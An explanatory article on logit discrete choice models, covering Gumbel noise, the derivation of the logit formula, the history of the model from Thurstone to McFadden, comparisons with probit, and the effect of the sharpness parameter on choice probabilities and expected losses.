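# Logit choice models: Gumbel noise, the sharpness parameter and feedback between choices

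## Why the same person or population does not always choose the same option

A logit choice model is a formula for the probability that someone picks each option from a finite list. Transport planners use it to forecast how many commuters will drive or take the train, market researchers to predict which brand shoppers will buy, and labour economists to model choices of occupation. In game theory it describes players who usually, but not always, make their best move. Its inputs are a number for how attractive each option is and one more number for how closely choices follow attractiveness.

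Logit choice models exist because people facing the same measured facts don't always make the same choice. Two commuters with the same street, income and journey may travel to work by different means, and a person shown the same pair of lotteries twice in an hour may pick a different one each time. If everybody always took the option that looks best on the measured facts, neither would happen, so something else must also affect the decision.

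### The random utility rule

The choice set is the complete list of options a person can pick from on a given occasion. The list must be finite and cover every possibility, if necessary through an entry such as "other", and picking one option must rule out the rest. Choice sets differ between people. For example, someone without a car may have only the train and the bus.

Take a commuter who can travel by car, train or bus. Each option i has a systematic utility V_i, a fixed number for its general attractiveness, which in travel studies usually depends on things like journey time and cost. Suppose the systematic utilities are 2 for the car, 1 for the train and 0 for the bus. The model adds to each a random term, the noise ε_i, which stands for everything that V_i leaves out. The commuter then takes the option with the highest total:

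choose i if V_i + ε_i ≥ V_j + ε_j for every other option j.

This is the random utility rule, and a model in which people follow it is a random utility model. The noise is the only source of randomness, so once its values are fixed, the choice is certain. If the noise is 0.1 for the car, 1.6 for the train and −0.3 for the bus, the total utilities are 2.1, 2.6 and −0.3, and the commuter takes the train even though the car has the higher systematic utility.

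How often that happens depends on the distribution of the noise. In the logit model the noise terms are independent of one another and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of option i is then

P(i) = exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j),

where the sum runs over the whole choice set. The parameter β is the sharpness, the inverse of the scale of the noise. A large β means little noise, so that the option with the highest systematic utility nearly always wins. At β = 1 the commuter's probabilities work out as follows.

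| Option | Systematic utility V | exp(V) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Train | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Bus | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

The formula gives the car a probability of about two in three. That could mean that two people in three choose the car, or that the same person chooses it on two mornings in three, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

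### Two readings of the noise

Suppose a thousand commuters face the same journey times and fares. One works next door to the station, another carries tools, and a third feels ill on buses. Each knows which option suits them and would pick it again tomorrow. The planner sees only the times and fares, so these private reasons are treated as noise. About 665 of the thousand drive because their circumstances favour the car. The probability describes what an outsider can predict about a commuter picked at random from the group, even though no commuter chooses randomly.

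Economists, including Daniel McFadden, have mostly treated each individual's choice as deterministic and attributed the uncertainty to the analyst's lack of information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the background paper for that year's economics prize, contrasts McFadden's approach with an older one from psychology, in which a person's choice is itself probabilistic.

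The psychological version goes back to experiments in which one observer judges the same things repeatedly. Such an observer is inconsistent. Someone who compares two handwriting specimens may judge the first better today and the second better next week, though neither has changed. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone concluded that a person's inner response to a specimen fluctuates around a most common value. The judgment flips when the response to the better specimen happens to fall below the response to the worse one. The commuter's choice varies in the same way if one person's feelings about driving, trains and buses shift a little from morning to morning. Over a thousand mornings, that person drives on about 665.

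An example from Batley (2007), *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, shows why the two readings can give the same shares. One person chooses among three options on five occasions. Two of the options always have utilities of 2 and 3, and the third has a utility of 4 on two occasions and 1 on the other three. The person always picks the option with the highest utility, so they choose the variable option twice, the option with utility 3 three times, and the option with utility 2 never. The shares are therefore 2/5, 3/5 and 0. If the five occasions are instead treated as five people with fixed tastes who each choose once, the utilities and the shares stay the same.

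Daniel McFadden (1976) compared two models of choice in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. In the first, one subject draws a new utility function for every choice and then maximises it. In the second, many people have different tastes that never change, and the experimenter picks people at random and lets each of them choose only once. McFadden called the two models "formally equivalent". This was welcome to economists because the second model keeps the textbook assumption that people have stable preferences and act on them.

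One limit of the equivalence is that it requires each person to choose only once. When the same thousand commuters are asked on two different mornings, nobody switches if the noise stands for lasting differences between people. If each commuter's noise instead takes new, independent values every morning, the chance that a given commuter makes the same choice twice is 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.51, so nearly half of them switch. Each morning's totals look the same in both cases, apart from sampling error, so only records that follow individuals can distinguish the two.

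The other limit, which Thurstone recognized, is the shape of the distribution. For one observer, he defined the psychological scale so that the fluctuations followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, but for a group in which each member judges once, he had to assume normality. He thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting, where it could fail if the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Similarly, if half the commuters in a town hate trains and half love them, their choices will not vary like those of one commuter whose mood changes slightly.

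When experiments repeat the same choice, people reverse a substantial fraction of their decisions, whether the trials are days or only minutes apart (Strzalecki, 2025, *Stochastic Choice Theory*). Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, also found persistent variation when they gave people repeated pairs of lotteries. The variation was associated with conflicts between conspicuous features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the extreme outcomes, and neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. This suggests that the "noise" in one person's choices may have a good deal of structure.

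Treating each person's choices as purely deterministic is a convenience. McFadden said nearly as much in 1976, when he suggested that random preferences within each subject might be the sounder assumption about behaviour, and that a population might be a mixture of people who each choose with some randomness. The question would then be how much of the variation is within people and how much is between them. Many surveys contain both kinds of variation because, as Batley points out, researchers who use hypothetical choices typically ask each of many respondents to make several.

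### Origins of the model

Thurstone used the inconsistency of his observers to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a child's drawing. If people nearly always prefer drawing A to drawing B, the two must lie far apart on the scale relative to the fluctuations, while an even split means they have the same position. In the simplest of his five cases, where the fluctuations are equally large for every drawing and unrelated to each other, the distance between two drawings is 1.414 times the normal-curve score of the observed proportion. When A wins 84 per cent of the comparisons, that score is about 1, so A sits about 1.4 units above B, where one unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuations for one drawing. This is a random utility model for two options with normal noise.

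Biologists arrived at much the same curve by studying insecticides. William Greene, in *Qualitative Variables*, a history of statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes, traces this work to Chester Bliss, who in 1934 studied how the share of pests killed rises with the dose. Bliss supposed that each insect has a fixed resistance and dies if the dose exceeds it. If resistance is normally distributed, the share killed rises with the dose along an S-shaped curve. This is a pure case of the population reading, since no single insect does anything random. In the 1940s and 1950s Joseph Berkson proposed replacing the normal curve with the logistic one because it made the arithmetic easier and the numerical difference was small. The two-option logit formula is this logistic curve.

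The formula for any number of options has a separate origin in psychology. In 1959 Duncan Luce started from an axiom about choice probabilities, without assuming that people maximise anything. The axiom is roughly that adding further options leaves the relative odds between two options unchanged. It follows that every option has a positive scale value and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its value. Setting the scale value equal to exp(βV) gives the logit formula.

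The economist Jacob Marschak made that connection. In the 1950s he was one of several economists who tried to build a consumer with unstable choices into economic theory, an episode studied in Lenfant's *Probabilizing the consumer* (2018). In 1960 Marschak and H. D. Block proved that every model of Luce's kind has a random utility model that yields the same probabilities. Their proof showed that suitable noise exists but did not construct it. Batley stresses that the randomness in Marschak's work came from a single individual whose ranking of the options could change between repetitions of the same choice.

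McFadden moved the model from the individual to the population and made it usable. According to McFadden, his interest came from the theory of Luce and Marschak and from a practical problem, Phoebe Cottingham's analysis of how officials select highway routes, and by 1965 he had written a computer program to estimate the model. His main paper on it appeared in 1974. The key step was to write systematic utility as a weighted sum of things an analyst can record, such as travel time and cost, and to estimate the weights from data. Maximum likelihood does this by picking the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For the logit model, the likelihood has no false peaks where a computer search could get stuck.

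In 1974, McFadden attributed the noise to the idiosyncrasies of an individual's tastes. By 2000, Batley notes, he called it simply "unobserved factors", which could cover almost any source of randomness.

The opening of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) around San Francisco provided a test of the model. In Access Magazine, McFadden later described how his team surveyed travellers before the system opened, forecast their choices, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once the trains were running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of all work trips. The team's model predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure was 6.2 per cent. McFadden thought the result was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because the team had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. The first error would tend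 to raise the BART forecast and the second to lower it, so the close match is weaker support for the model than it looks. The forecast was still far more accurate than the official one, which was loosely based on flows between zones and ignored the circumstances of individual travellers.

Logit models use Gumbel noise rather than the more obvious choice, Thurstone's normal noise, because it gives the choice probabilities a simple formula for any number of options. Normal noise is no harder to use than the logistic curve when there are two options, but with three or more the probabilities become integrals that have no simple formula. In 1976 McFadden judged these integrals easy to calculate numerically for three options, demanding for four or five and impractical beyond that. He also showed that if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, a random utility model reproduces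 Luce's probabilities if and only if the noise is Gumbel.

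## How Gumbel noise produces the logit formula

The noise in a logit model follows the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians otherwise use for extremes such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. The probability that a noise term is at most x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−βx)),

and differentiating gives the density

f(x) = β exp(−βx) exp(−exp(−βx)).

The density peaks at x = 0. The mean is γ/β, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and the variance is π²/(6β²), so the standard deviation is about 1.28/β. Doubling the sharpness β therefore halves the typical size of the noise. The right tail is much longer than the left. At β = 1, a noise term is above 2 about 12.7 per cent of the time and below −2 only about 0.06 per cent of the time. The positive mean does not affect choices, because adding the same constant to every option's total does not change their order.

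Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) use this noise to model a hiring site in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*. The site adds Gumbel noise to each candidate's true value and ranks the candidates by the total. The paper defines a site as more accurate when its noise has a smaller standard deviation, which means a larger β.

### Averaging over the winner's noise

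Take the commuter again, with V equal to 2 for the car, 1 for the train and 0 for the bus. Let option i be the car, and suppose for the moment that its noise has the value x. The car's total utility is then V_i + x, and it beats option j if ε_j is below x + V_i − V_j. From the definition of the Gumbel distribution, that happens with probability

exp(−exp(−β(x + V_i − V_j))).

Suppose β = 1 and the car's noise is 0. The car is chosen if the train's noise is below 1, which has probability 0.692, and the bus's noise is below 2, which has probability 0.873. The noise terms are independent, so the probability that both conditions hold is the product, 0.605. It rises to 0.831 if the car's noise is 1 and falls to 0.255 if it is −1.

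The overall probability of driving is the average of these numbers over all values of the car's noise, weighted by the density:

P(i) = ∫ f(x) · Π_{j≠i} exp(−exp(−β(x + V_i − V_j))) dx.

For most distributions a computer would have to take over here. Gumbel noise allows two simplifications. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the whole product collapses into one exponential. The density also contains the factor exp(−exp(−βx)), which is exactly what the product is missing, namely the term for j = i. The integral becomes

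P(i) = ∫ β exp(−βx) exp(−S exp(−βx)) dx, with S = Σ_j exp(β(V_j − V_i)),

where the sum now runs over the whole choice set. Substitute t = exp(−βx). As x goes from −∞ to ∞, t goes from ∞ down to 0, and β exp(−βx) dx turns into −dt. This leaves

P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−St) dt = 1/S = exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j).

For the car, S = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503, so 1/S = 0.665. Mukoyama (2019), in *Discrete Choice with Random Utility*, gives the same derivation in terms of the noise scale 1/β, with the noise shifted to have mean zero.

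If ε is Gumbel noise, exp(−βε) follows an exponential distribution, the standard model of a waiting time. Choosing the option with the highest total is therefore equivalent to choosing the option that arrives first, where option i arrives at an average rate of exp(βV_i). In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) uses this race to prove that Gumbel noise yields Luce's choice probabilities for any number of options, a result he credits to Holman and Marley.

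### Replacing the rivals with the best of them

An option wins if it beats its best rival, so it is enough to know how the best rival's total utility varies. This is the route that Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, takes. The total utility of option j is at most x with probability exp(−exp(βV_j) exp(−βx)). The highest total in a group is at most x only if every total in the group is, so the probabilities multiply:

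P(highest total ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx) Σ_j exp(βV_j)).

This is another Gumbel distribution with the same β, moved to the right by

V* = (1/β) ln Σ_j exp(βV_j).

A group of options therefore behaves like a single option with systematic utility V*. At β = 1, V* for the train and bus together is ln(2.718 + 1) = 1.313.

The commuter now has only two options, the car and the combined rival, and only the difference between their noise terms matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale has a logistic distribution:

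P(ε_j − ε_i ≤ d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

The logistic curve is symmetric because the skew of one noise term cancels the skew of the other. Setting d = V_i − V* gives the probability of option i as 1/(1 + exp(−β(V_i − V*))), and substituting the expression for V* gives the logit formula. For the car, V_i exceeds the combined rival's V* by 0.687, which again gives a probability of 0.665.

Both steps require the noise terms to have the same scale, β. If β differed between the train and the bus, the exponent would contain two different powers of exp(−x), and the higher of the two totals would no longer follow a Gumbel distribution.

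### The expected value of the best option

The same result, applied to the whole choice set, gives the utility that the chooser can expect to end up with. The highest total follows a Gumbel distribution moved to the right by the V* of all the options, so its mean is

E[highest total] = (1/β) ln Σ_j exp(βV_j) + γ/β.

Economists call the first term the log-sum. For the commuter it is 2.408, compared with 2 if the car were the only option. The train and the bus together add 0.408, even though both have lower systematic utility than the car, because the noise sometimes makes one of them the best choice. Withdrawing the bus would lower the log-sum by 0.094. Planners can use such differences to value a new service or the closure of an old one.

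Differentiating the log-sum with respect to V_i gives

exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j) = P(i).

The reason is that a small improvement to the train raises the highest total only when that total is the train's, which happens with probability 0.245. If the train's systematic utility rises by 0.1, the log-sum rises by 0.0254. This is slightly more than 0.1 × 0.245 because a few commuters switch to the train and also gain. The argument does not depend on Gumbel noise. *A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* (2023) presents the general version, the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, in which the expected maximum is called the surplus function, McFadden's term.

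In a logit model, people who choose an unpopular option are, on average, no worse off than everyone else. This property does depend on the noise being Gumbel, and it follows from Mukoyama's calculation of the expected maximum. Only 9 per cent of people take the bus, but their noise favours it by enough, on average, to make up for its deficit of 2, so their average total utility is the same as that of the people who drive.

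### What the formula implies about the noise

The argument so far runs from the noise to the formula. Whether it also runs backwards depends on the number of options.

With two options, the logit formula holds whenever the difference between the noise terms is logistic. Gumbel noise has this property, and so does its mirror image, with the long tail on the left, because reversing both noise terms only changes the sign of their difference, whose distribution is symmetric. Yellott also describes a third distribution with logistic differences, constructed by R. G. Laha in 1964. Its defining expression takes up at least a page, and Yellott thought nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it, but no experiment with pairs could rule it out.

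Suppose there are only three options, and their noise terms are independent and have the same distribution. If the model matches the logit formula for every possible set of systematic utilities, both when people choose among all three options and when they choose between any two, then the noise must be Gumbel, apart from a shift and a change of scale. A single set of observed shares from a three-way choice is no evidence for Gumbel noise, because other distributions can produce the same shares with different utilities.

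The third option helps because ε₂ − ε₁ and ε₃ − ε₁ both contain ε₁. The formula determines how these two differences vary together, which gives more information about ε₁ than either difference alone. Yellott's proof uses characteristic functions, which represent distributions in a form where adding independent variables becomes multiplication. If two noise distributions make the same predictions for three options, then, once their scales match, the ratio h of their characteristic functions must satisfy h(s)h(t) = h(s + t). This ratio is always defined because the characteristic function of the Gumbel is never zero. The only admissible solutions shift the distribution left or right.

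McFadden's 1974 proof needed an extra technical condition on the noise, called translation completeness, and an earlier proof by Yellott needed a different one. The 1977 theorem needs neither. (McFadden also called the distribution the Weibull, which Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, identifies as a mistake.)

Three options are also enough to identify many other kinds of noise, including the normal and the exponential, because the same argument works for any distribution whose characteristic function is never zero. In 1978 Yellott found an exception among the remaining distributions, having conjectured a year earlier that there were none. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* extends this finding by showing that, for any number n, there are two different types of noise that give identical predictions for n options but different ones for n + 1. Pairs of options are enough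 to identify normal noise because, by a theorem Harald Cramér proved in 1936, the difference between two independent terms can be normal only if both terms are.

All these results require the noise terms to be independent. A bad mood that makes every journey less appealing by the same amount adds a shared random term to the noise of all three options. This term changes the distribution of the noise but never changes which option is chosen, so it is undetectable from choice data.

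Yellott also looked for a weaker assumption about behaviour that would imply Gumbel noise. Someone chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then faces the same choice with k identical cups of coffee, k cups of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The highest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by (ln k)/β. All three drinks gain this same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. If the noise instead had an upper limit, the highest draw for each drink would approach that limit as k grew, and the probability of choosing the drink with the highest systematic utility would approach 1. The example assumes that identical cups of coffee have independent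 noise, which is hard to defend.

### Comparison with normal noise

A random utility model with normal noise is a probit model. For a fair comparison with the logit, both kinds of noise should have the same variance. With two options, the difference between their noise terms then has a standard deviation of π/(β√3), or about 1.81/β, in both models. The table shows how often a person chooses the worse option as the utility gap grows.

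| Utility gap, in standard deviations of the noise difference | Worse option, logit | Worse option, probit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 0.003% |

For pairs, Luce's and Thurstone's models make almost identical predictions near indifference and never differ by more than about 2.3 percentage points. Luce published a table comparing them in 1959. According to Yellott, paired comparisons that Dawkins reported in 1969 fitted both models and Dawkins's own threshold model about equally well. For pairs, the threshold model is equivalent to a model with a third kind of noise, the exponential. With three options, no random utility model of this type can reproduce the threshold model's predictions, so the good fit to pairs is little help in deciding which mechanism is right.

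Logit and probit differ much more, in relative terms, for choices that are nearly certain. At a utility gap of four standard deviations, 100,000 choices would include about 71 mistakes under logit and about 3 under probit. Under logit, each extra unit of utility gap divides the odds of a mistake by the same factor, exp(β), whereas under probit the factor keeps growing. A single absurd choice in a dataset therefore has more influence on a fitted probit model than on a fitted logit model.

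The shape of the noise has further effects when there are more than two options. The next table shows the commuter's choice under three kinds of noise with equal variance.

| Noise | Car | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Normal | 65.7% | 26.1% | 8.2% |
| Mirror-image Gumbel | 70.2% | 24.5% | 5.3% |

The Gumbel and its mirror image give the same choice probabilities for any pair of options, but here their predictions for the bus differ by a factor of 1.7. Independent normal noise also violates Luce's axiom, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out. With this noise, the commuter's odds of choosing the car over the train are 2.44 when those are the only options and 2.52 when the bus is also available. Under logit, they are 2.72 in both cases.

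Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, argue that economists have paid too little attention to this asymmetry. Their example is a shop with five pairs of running shoes whose systematic utilities range from 0.25 to 2. Customers try on all five pairs, and the noise is what they learn about the fit. With Gumbel noise, the least attractive pair gets 7.6 per cent of sales and the most attractive gets 43.7 per cent. The figures are 3.2 and 52.7 per cent with mirror-image noise, and about 6 and 45 per cent with normal noise of the same variance. Gumbel noise suits cases where trying on a shoe occasionally reveals a superb fit, which can lead a customer to buy a pair that had looked poor. Mirror-image noise suits cases where trying on a shoe occasionally reveals a terrible fit. This mostly rules shoes out, so customers usually buy the pair that looked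 best.

The choice between them is an empirical matter. Carson and colleagues fitted both models to six datasets from textbooks and well-known papers. The mirror-image version fitted better than the logit in all six, and better than independent normal noise in five. Six datasets are too few to establish which shape is more common in general, and the ranking could change in models that also allow tastes to differ between people. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that Gumbel noise is a harmless default.

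The asymmetry also matters when people name the option they like least. With Gumbel noise, the probability that the bus has the lowest total utility is 0.702. Applying the logit formula to the negatives of the systematic utilities would give 0.665. The two differ because the option with the lowest total has the highest negative total, and the negative of Gumbel noise is its mirror image, which has a different distribution. Yellott's theorem explains a result that Luce proved in 1959, that no model of this kind can satisfy Luce's axiom for both best and worst choices unless all the options are equally likely.

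### The assumptions behind the derivation

Apart from the Gumbel shape itself, the derivation relies on four assumptions.

- The noise adds to systematic utility. This is less restrictive than it looks, because applying the same increasing function to every total leaves the choice unchanged. Taking exponentials, for example, turns the model into one with positive utilities and multiplicative noise.
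- The noise terms are independent across options. This allows the probabilities of beating the train and beating the bus to be multiplied. It fails if a dislike of crowds counts against both.
- The noise has the same scale for every option. Otherwise the exponentials do not combine into the single sum S. The assumption would be doubtful if people knew the car journey well but had widely varying impressions of a new train line.
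- The distribution of the noise does not depend on V. Without this, a fare cut could change the noise as well as the systematic utility, and the formula could not predict its effect from the change in V alone.

Whether these assumptions hold depends partly on how the analyst specifies V. The noise is whatever V leaves out, so its distribution depends on that specification, as Kanazawa emphasises in *On Cardinalization of Consumer Utility in Discrete Choice Models*. For example, if a planner's data omit crowding, it becomes part of the noise for both the train and the bus, which makes their noise terms correlated. Measuring crowding and including it in V with the right weight removes that source of correlation.

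## What the sharpness parameter does to a single choice

The commuter's probabilities so far are all for β = 1. The next table varies the sharpness and keeps the systematic utilities at 2, 1 and 0.

| β | Car | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

At β = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 12.8, much larger than the utility gaps of 1 and 2, so the commuter is almost equally likely to choose any of the options. At β = 3 the standard deviation is 0.43, and the commuter chooses the car 19 times in 20.

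The best option is not always the only one that gains from a higher β. Differentiating the logit formula gives

dP(i)/dβ = P(i)(V_i − V̄),

where V̄ is the average systematic utility of the options, with their current choice probabilities as weights. A small rise in β helps every option above this average and hurts every option below it. Suppose a better timetable raises the train's systematic utility to 1.5. The train's probability is 0.333 at β = 0 and climbs to 0.363 at β = 0.5, because commuters leave the bus faster than they leave the train for the car. After that the car's advantage takes over, and by β = 3 the train is down to 0.182.

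### The product of sharpness and the utility gap

Utility appears in the logit formula only multiplied by β. Tripling every systematic utility therefore has the same effect as tripling β, so utilities of 6, 3 and 0 at β = 1 give the last row of the table. For the same reason, we cannot separate β from the size of the utility gaps by observing choices alone. The unit of β is the inverse of the unit of utility. If utility is in pounds, a β of 2 per pound is the same as a β of 0.02 per penny.

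A value of β therefore means little without the size of the payoff gaps. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) plot the two-option logit curve for gaps from −20 to 20. The curve is a gentle S at β = 0.2 and looks almost like a step at β = 2, which they describe as essentially putting a probability of 1 on the better option. That is fair for most of the gaps they plot, but with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5, the better option has a probability of only 0.73.

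Dividing the formula for option i by the formula for option j cancels the sum and leaves

P(i)/P(j) = exp(βΔ), so ln[P(i)/P(j)] = βΔ,

where Δ is the utility gap V_i − V_j. The left-hand side of the second equation is the log-odds. It is a straight line in the gap, with slope β. Probabilities follow a curve instead, as the figures for two options show.

| βΔ | Odds of the better option | Its probability |
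|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

Each step multiplies the odds by 2.718. The first step adds 23 percentage points to the probability and the last adds about 1.

Alorić, Sollich and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets*, describe 1/β as the scale below which traders no longer distinguish much between returns. This is a useful way to read the parameter, but the change is gradual. When two returns differ by exactly 1/β, traders already choose the better option 73 per cent of the time.

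### The slope of the curve

With two options, the better one has probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), and the other has 1 − P = exp(−βΔ)/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Differentiating P with respect to the gap gives

dP/dΔ = β exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ))² = βP(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest at even odds, where it equals 1/4, so the curve is never steeper than β/4. When P is 95 per cent, the slope is about a fifth of that maximum. Woerman's lecture slides on the logit model, *Week 4*, give the same expression for the effect of an option's own utility on its probability, with any number of options.

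Suppose β = 1 and a faster train adds 0.2 to the train's systematic utility. A commuter who was indifferent between car and train now takes the train 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. One who took it 5 per cent of the time now takes it 6 per cent of the time, and one who took it 95 per cent of the time now takes it 95.9 per cent of the time. The log-odds rise by 0.2 in all three cases, but the probability changes most for commuters who were close to indifferent.

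The curve also gets narrower as β rises. A probability of 90 per cent corresponds to log-odds of ln 9, or 2.197, and 10 per cent corresponds to −2.197. Moving from 10 to 90 per cent therefore takes a change of 4.39/β in the utility gap, which is 43.9 units at β = 0.1 and 1.46 at β = 3.

### Near-certainty and the number of rivals

If "near-deterministic" means that the better of two options is chosen 99 per cent of the time, βΔ must reach ln 99, or about 4.6. For 99.9 per cent it must reach 6.9, and a further tenfold reduction in mistakes adds another 2.3. Someone who makes 100 independent choices at the 99 per cent level still has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong.

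These thresholds apply to two options. Suppose instead that the best option faces n − 1 rivals, all with the same systematic utility, Δ below the best. The logit formula becomes

P(best) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−βΔ)).

The best option wins half the time only when βΔ = ln(n − 1).

| Number of rivals | P(best) at βΔ = 4.6 | βΔ needed for 50% | βΔ needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 4.6 |
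| 9 | 92% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 50% | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 999 | 9% | 6.9 | 11.5 |

With 99 equal rivals, each wins only about once in 200 choices, but together they win as often as the best option. In general, n − 1 equal rivals behave like a single option whose systematic utility is higher than each rival's by ln(n − 1)/β. A sharpness that looks high in a two-option experiment can therefore be far too low to pick out the best of a thousand products.

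This can happen even when the rivals are unequal. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) contains a short proof that, when all utilities lie between 0 and 1, none of n options can have a probability above exp(β)/n. The odds between any two options are at most exp(β), so if one option has probability P, each of the others has at least P exp(−β). Since the n probabilities add up to 1, P can be at most exp(β)/n. With 1,000 options and β = 4.6, no option can be chosen more than 10 per cent of the time.

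Long lists of options are common in experiments too. *Predicting continuous outcomes* applies the logit formula to people's predictions of a whole number from 0 to 100, which gives 101 possible responses. If one response were more attractive by Δ than the other 100, and those were equally attractive, βΔ would have to be 4.6 for people to give that response half the time.

### The two limits

As β goes to 0, every exponential in the formula goes to 1 and every option's probability goes to 1/n. Close to this limit,

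P(i) ≈ 1/n + (β/n)(V_i − average V),

where the average now gives every option equal weight. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives the car 0.367, the train 0.333 and the bus 0.300, almost exactly the figures in the first table.

As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing a single best option goes to 1. If several options tie exactly for the highest systematic utility, they share the probability equally, as Bierlaire shows. For example, raising the train's systematic utility to 2 gives the car and the train half the commuters each, however large β becomes. The noise shrinks towards zero, but any noise is enough to break an exact tie, and each tied option is equally likely to come out ahead. *EvoQRE* (2026), which applies the logit formula to simulated road traffic, has the same limit, a uniform choice among the best actions.

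As β increases, near-ties are the last choices to become predictable. If the car has a systematic utility of 2 and the train 1.99, travellers choosing between the two pick the car only 73 per cent of the time at β = 100, and β must reach about 460 before they pick it 99 per cent of the time. At any finite β, a small enough gap in utility leaves the choice close to 50-50.

Whether a given β counts as "high" depends on how far apart the options' values are. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) considers a person choosing between two slot machines with expected values between 0 and 1, and reports from experience that raising β above about 10 makes little further difference to behaviour. This is right for the paper's example with values of 0.99 and 0.01, where the person already chooses the better machine 99.99 per cent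 of the time at β = 10. But in its other example, with values of 0.51 and 0.49, the person chooses the better machine only 55 per cent of the time at β = 10, and β would have to be about 230 for that to reach 99 per cent. An experiment with many close pairs would therefore still reveal differences in sharpness well above β = 10.

### The cost of noise when it is error

Suppose now that systematic utility is everything the person cares about and the noise is a mistake in judging it. Choosing the worse of two options costs Δ and happens with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), so the expected loss is

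L = Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

The following figures are for β = 1.

| Utility gap Δ | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.189 |
| 1.28 | 21.8% | 0.278 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.033 |

Goeree and colleagues stress that in these models people make an error less often when it would lose them more. The expected loss L is the probability of an error times the loss it causes, and it peaks at an intermediate gap between the options. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives (βΔ − 1) exp(βΔ) = 1, which holds at βΔ ≈ 1.28. The largest possible expected loss is about 0.28/β, at a gap where the person makes the wrong choice a little more than one time in five. Help with a decision is therefore most valuable when the options differ by a moderate amount, because people get the easy choices right anyway and lose almost nothing by choosing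 wrongly between nearly equal options.

Doubling β halves this worst-case expected loss, while adding options increases it. With 999 inferior options of equal value, the loss peaks at about 4.4/β, some sixteen times the two-option figure.

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) proves a limit on the expected loss that holds for any n options whose payoffs differ by at most 1. Call an option bad if its payoff is at least ln(nβ)/β below the best. It is then at most 1/(nβ) times as likely to be chosen as the best option, so all the bad options together have a probability of at most 1/β. Choosing one loses at most 1, so they add at most 1/β to the expected loss. The remaining options add less than ln(nβ)/β, so the total is at most (ln(nβ) + 1)/β. The limit is loose: with 1,000 options and β = 100 it is 0.125, while the largest expected loss when the rivals all have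 equal payoffs is 0.044.

For the commuter, whose best option is worth 2, the expected loss is 0.93 at β = 0.1, 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3. The loss always falls as β rises, because V̄ increases at a rate equal to the variance of systematic utility across the person's choices, and a variance is never negative.

### No loss when the noise is taste

If the noise is part of what people want, these losses do not exist. The person who takes the bus because driving makes them anxious has chosen the option with the highest total utility, and a planner who records a loss of 2 has left the anxiety out of V.

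The two interpretations can lead to opposite advice from the same data on how people travel. Suppose β = 1 and the city considers making everyone drive. The average commuter would gain 0.42 if the noise is error, because nobody would take the train or the bus by mistake any more, but would lose 0.41 if the noise is taste, because the log-sum would fall from 2.408 to 2.

The value of having a choice also depends on whether the noise represents taste or error. Adding a second option with the same systematic utility as the first raises the log-sum by ln 2/β. If the noise represents taste, that increase is the value of the extra option, 0.69 at β = 1 and 6.9 at β = 0.1. The value is higher at low β because people differ more in what suits them. The extra option is worth nothing if the noise is error.

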